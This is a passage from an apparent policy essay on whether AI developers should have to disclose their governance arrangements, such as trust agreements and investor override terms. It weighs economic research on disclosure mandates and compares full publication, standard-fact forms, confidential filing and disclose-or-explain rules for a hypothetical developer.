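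The argument depends on outsiders being unsure whether the developer has anything to publish, so it applies better to side agreements than to a trust the developer has already announced. *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, a 2021 paper that builds on this model, also finds an opposing effect, because a manager who picks the safer project makes fewer mistakes later when information is scarce. If an opponent is more likely than the firm to have the evidence, Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the firm becomes too cautious instead. A developer in a lawsuit with a rival may be in that position.

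### Too much disclosure

The case against mandates starts with the cost of disclosure. Jovanovic found that, in his model, firms disclose more than is best for society even without a mandate and even if the information has some social value, and that the best policy would be to subsidize sales without disclosure. But his conclusions seem to depend on special features of the model, as he acknowledged, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything. AI developers can mislead without lying by publishing a flattering summary. Disclosure also wastes little when the document already exists and is cheap to publish.

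Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue, in *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, find that a well-designed mandate can replace some excessive voluntary disclosure. In their model, the law requires firms to disclose news below a certain level, firms with very good news disclose it by choice, and those in between stay silent.

Suppose, in the fixed-cost example, that the law requires every developer scoring below 20 to publish. Any silent developer must then score at least 20, so outsiders think better of silence, and the voluntary threshold rises from 20 to 40. Four-fifths of developers still publish, at the same total cost, but the silent ones now score between 20 and 40 instead of between 0 and 20, and everyone can see which developers are weakest. Legislators couldn't base such a rule on a score, but they could require developers to publish particular clauses, such as any term that lets investors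 overrule or dissolve a trust.

A duty to disclose can also make firms behave worse in order to look good. Aghamolla and Matsuno (2026) study a seller whose past trades reveal something about the quality of what it sells. They find that letting the seller hide past trades can be better for welfare than always disclosing them, because it weakens the seller's incentive for "destructive signaling". Similarly, a developer that had to announce every amendment might reject a sensible one because outsiders could see any change as a retreat.

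### Firms that would rather not know

Another objection is that a duty to reveal information discourages firms from gathering it. As Polinsky and Shavell (2012) explain, a company that must disclose any product risk it finds has less reason to test its products. If the effect is strong enough, firms have little to disclose, which defeats the purpose of the duty. Ding cites a 2026 paper by Friehe and Schulte that compares how mandatory and voluntary disclosure of product risks affect testing.

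This is a serious objection to some AI laws, because a developer that must publish every dangerous capability it finds might look less hard for them. But the theory is mixed. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that mandates are desirable for sellers. Buyers, however, might need the freedom to stay silent so that they have a reason to learn something useful. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* later showed that a mandate no longer produces the ideal outcome if owners already know more than buyers before they investigate.

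None of this matters much for a trust agreement. The developer negotiated and signed the agreement, so it can't avoid knowing the terms, and keeping them secret does not encourage any research. Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024), in *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, reach a similar conclusion about companies and their suppliers. When a company doesn't know its suppliers' social and environmental impacts, voluntary disclosure gives the market the most information, because it encourages the company to investigate. When the company already knows, mandatory disclosure does better.

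The objection still applies to legal opinions about the text, which a developer might not commission if it had to publish them. A disclosure law should therefore cover only the documents themselves.

A mandate might also affect what firms build. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended an exemption that had kept some reports of harm from medical devices out of public view, and released 6 million of them. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17 percent, mainly because of what firms learned about competitors' products, not because they could no longer hide their own problems. Similarly, a developer that found out how easily investors could overrule its rivals' trusts might feel less pressure to strengthen its own. It might instead try to stand out by strengthening its trust, and the medical device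 study doesn't show which is more likely.

### Firms that leave

A firm may also avoid a disclosure duty by moving somewhere the duty doesn't apply. The best evidence comes from the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic service that quoted share prices for small US companies. From 1999, a rule required companies on the board to file regular financial reports. Those that refused were removed but, according to the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004), could move to a service with fewer requirements, such as the Pink Sheets.

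In *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, Bushee and Leuz (2005) studied the effects of a disclosure rule for companies on the OTC Bulletin Board. The rule applied to 5,613 companies already on the board in January 1999, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton.

| Outcome | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Companies still on the board in June 2001 | 1,920 (34%) |
| Share of companies not previously filing with the SEC that left rather than comply | 74% |
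| Securities quoted on the Pink Sheets before the delistings | About 3,000 |
| Securities quoted on the Pink Sheets after them | More than 6,000 |

The rule mostly failed if its aim was to get secretive companies to report, but it did help the companies that stayed. The shares of those that started filing became easier to trade. Companies that had already been filing also gained, with higher share prices and permanently easier trading, although the rule had not changed their duties. Bushee and Leuz see this as a sign that disclosure rules benefit other firms, which supports Admati and Pfleiderer's argument. The departure of the least reliable companies may also have improved the board's reputation.

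Most of the companies that left were small, and for them the cost of reporting seems to have outweighed the benefits. Leuz suggested creating several market tiers with different requirements. For a large AI developer, though, the cost of publishing a document it already has is trivial next to its revenue. But it can stay private, which is its equivalent of moving to the Pink Sheets. As Anthropic showed, a developer can raise enormous sums before it lists, so it can easily postpone for years a duty that starts with a public share sale.

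A better trigger would be something the developer can't easily give up. California's SB 53 applies to developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue, whether or not they are publicly listed. A developer could escape a governance rule with the same trigger only by staying small, or possibly by giving up a large market.

### Terms that leave the document

Developers can also comply with a duty to publish a contract while leaving out terms they don't want made public. For example, an investor who wants a veto over the trustees can tell the chief executive that the next funding round depends on the trustees' cooperation. The condition isn't in writing, so the published agreement omits it and makes the trust look stronger than it is.

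Probably the most serious objection to mandating governance disclosure is that companies and investors could avoid it by relying on informal understandings instead of written terms. But courts can't easily enforce informal understandings, and a new chief executive may ignore them. This is why investors who put money into a company for many years usually want their rights in a contract. Legislators could further discourage avoidance by making any unpublished term that limits a trust's powers unenforceable. Investors who wanted a veto they could enforce in court would then have to let the public know about it.

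Terms that stay in the documents can still become uninformative if the law lets companies describe them loosely. Securities law often requires a company to disclose something only if it is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) summarizes a book chapter arguing that many decisions about materiality really come from weighing the costs of disclosure against the risk of liability. The chapter warns against relying too heavily on this test in place of line-item requirements, which specify exactly what a company must disclose.

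The specificity of a disclosure requirement matters a lot for governance terms. A duty to "describe material governance arrangements" would produce paragraphs that developers' lawyers could copy from one another. A law that asked what percentage of votes can dissolve the trust would require developers to give a number.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perils of Excessive Mandatory Disclosure* argues that managers already weigh the legal and reputational risks of manipulating information, and that public exposure and stricter enforcement of existing law could work better than new duties. Enforcement against misleading statements might have helped with xAI's false statements about its legal form, but it was unlikely to make Anthropic disclose the percentage it had omitted, because "a supermajority" was true.

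CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) describes a model in which companies are more willing to accept mandatory disclosure when enforcement is strong. A developer with strong governance terms gains little from a disclosure law that rivals with weaker terms can ignore.

### Four possible rules for one developer

The choice of rule matters as much as the choice between a mandate and none. Suppose a private developer has 100 voting shares, of which the founders own 30, and a trust that elects three of its five directors. The developer has told the public only that "a supermajority of stockholders" can change the trust. Three facts are private:

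- Holders of two-thirds of the shares can dissolve the trust.
- They need to give only ten days' notice.
- A letter from a cloud supplier says that it may cut the developer's computing capacity if the board delays a model's release by more than 60 days.

The trust is weaker than it looks because the other stockholders have 70 votes, enough to dissolve it without the founders. The supplier can also put heavy pressure on the trust's directors without voting.

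**Full publication** requires the developer to post the trust agreement, every amendment, and any contract that changes the trust's effect, with prices and technical details removed. Specialists can then read the exact definitions, including which shares count towards the two-thirds. If the rule defines related contracts broadly enough, the developer must publish the supplier's letter too.

A rule covering every document, however, gives the parties the strongest reason not to create one. The supplier could withdraw its letter and make the same threat in conversation. This would have a drawback for the supplier, since without the letter it might have to keep supplying capacity under its main contract, but the public could no longer find out about the threat. Most people also won't read the agreement, so they would depend on journalists to spot the ten-day notice period.

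Under a rule that requires only standard facts, the developer completes a short public form stating who elects and removes each director, what vote can overrule, amend or dissolve the trust, which shares count, and how much notice stockholders must give. It updates the form within a few days of any change. The public learns about the two-thirds vote and the ten-day notice, and can compare them with other developers' answers. Erlei and colleagues favor this kind of rule for AI products, suggesting that simple, enforceable disclosure requirements may work better than complex and complete ones. In their experiment, however, a partial label helped little when most systems were bad.

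Because the form covers only changes to these facts, the developer can fix minor clauses without announcing them, which reduces the problem that Aghamolla and Matsuno describe. But the supplier's letter doesn't give anyone a vote, so it wouldn't appear on the form. Once lawyers know what the form covers, they can put control in arrangements that it doesn't cover, and a reassuring official form might mislead readers more than the vague blog post did. The form could end with a question about any other agreement that penalizes the company for its directors' decisions. Answering it would require judgment, though, which would bring back some of the vagueness that the form was meant to remove.

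Under confidential filing, the developer sends everything to a regulator, as OpenAI does with its safety committee's contract in California. The regulator sees the letter as well as the agreement. For tests of dangerous capabilities, Ding similarly recommends mandatory confidential logs alongside voluntary public warnings.

Override terms are of little use to rivals, unlike those test results, so there is much less reason to keep them confidential. It is also unclear what the regulator would do with them. A weak trust is not illegal, so the regulator could know for years that investors were able to dissolve this one in ten days and have no power to act. Every developer, including this one, could truthfully announce that it had filed its governance documents with the government, so the announcement would be as uninformative as the "reviewed" certificate in Lizzeri's model.

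Under a disclose-or-explain rule, the developer must either publish the agreement or say publicly why it won't. This is the least burdensome rule, and it is flexible enough for a young company that is still negotiating. It also forces the developer to admit that the agreement exists, so outsiders can't mistake it for a developer that has none.

But the rule relies on outsiders to penalize a poor explanation, and their failure to penalize silence is a large part of the case for a mandate. This developer would probably cite confidentiality obligations to its investors, and others would soon give the same explanation. Stein-Perlman's public criticism in 2024 did not lead Anthropic to publish its agreement. The rule would be stronger if the law listed the acceptable reasons and made each one expire after a year.

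| Rule | Two-thirds vote and ten days | Supplier's letter | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Public | Public if the rule covers related contracts | Pushes terms into unwritten understandings |
| Standard facts only | Public | Hidden, unless a catch-all question covers it | Lawyers can design around the form |
| Confidential filing | Regulator only | Regulator only | The public learns nothing, and the regulator may be unable to act |
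| Disclose or explain | Probably hidden | Probably hidden | Stock excuses that nobody penalizes |

A combination of standard facts and confidential filing looks best for this developer. The public would get the most important numbers, and the regulator would have the narrow, feasible job of checking the form against the documents. The regulator would also see the supplier's letter and could insist that the developer mention it under the final question. Neither part would reveal a threat made over dinner, but full publication wouldn't either.

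Full publication would add useful information where the exact wording matters, as it did with the definition of "Founders" in Anthropic's certificate. A law could require it after a delay of, say, two years, by which time most negotiations with investors would be over.

In the United States, Congress or a state could require such disclosure more easily than the SEC could. *The Divergence of Mandatory Climate Disclosure* (2026) finds that the SEC faces significant administrative and constitutional hurdles in requiring broad climate disclosure, while the EU's institutions have clear authority to do so. The SEC also usually focuses on investors, and many of the people who would benefit from a governance form are not investors.

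The rule should apply to every developer above a certain size, including those without a trust or a nonprofit parent. If it covered only unusual structures, it would discourage developers from adopting them, and a developer with a mediocre trust could avoid embarrassment by abolishing the trust. A developer with an ordinary structure could complete the form in a few minutes by stating that its stockholders elect all the directors and that no outside body can overrule them.
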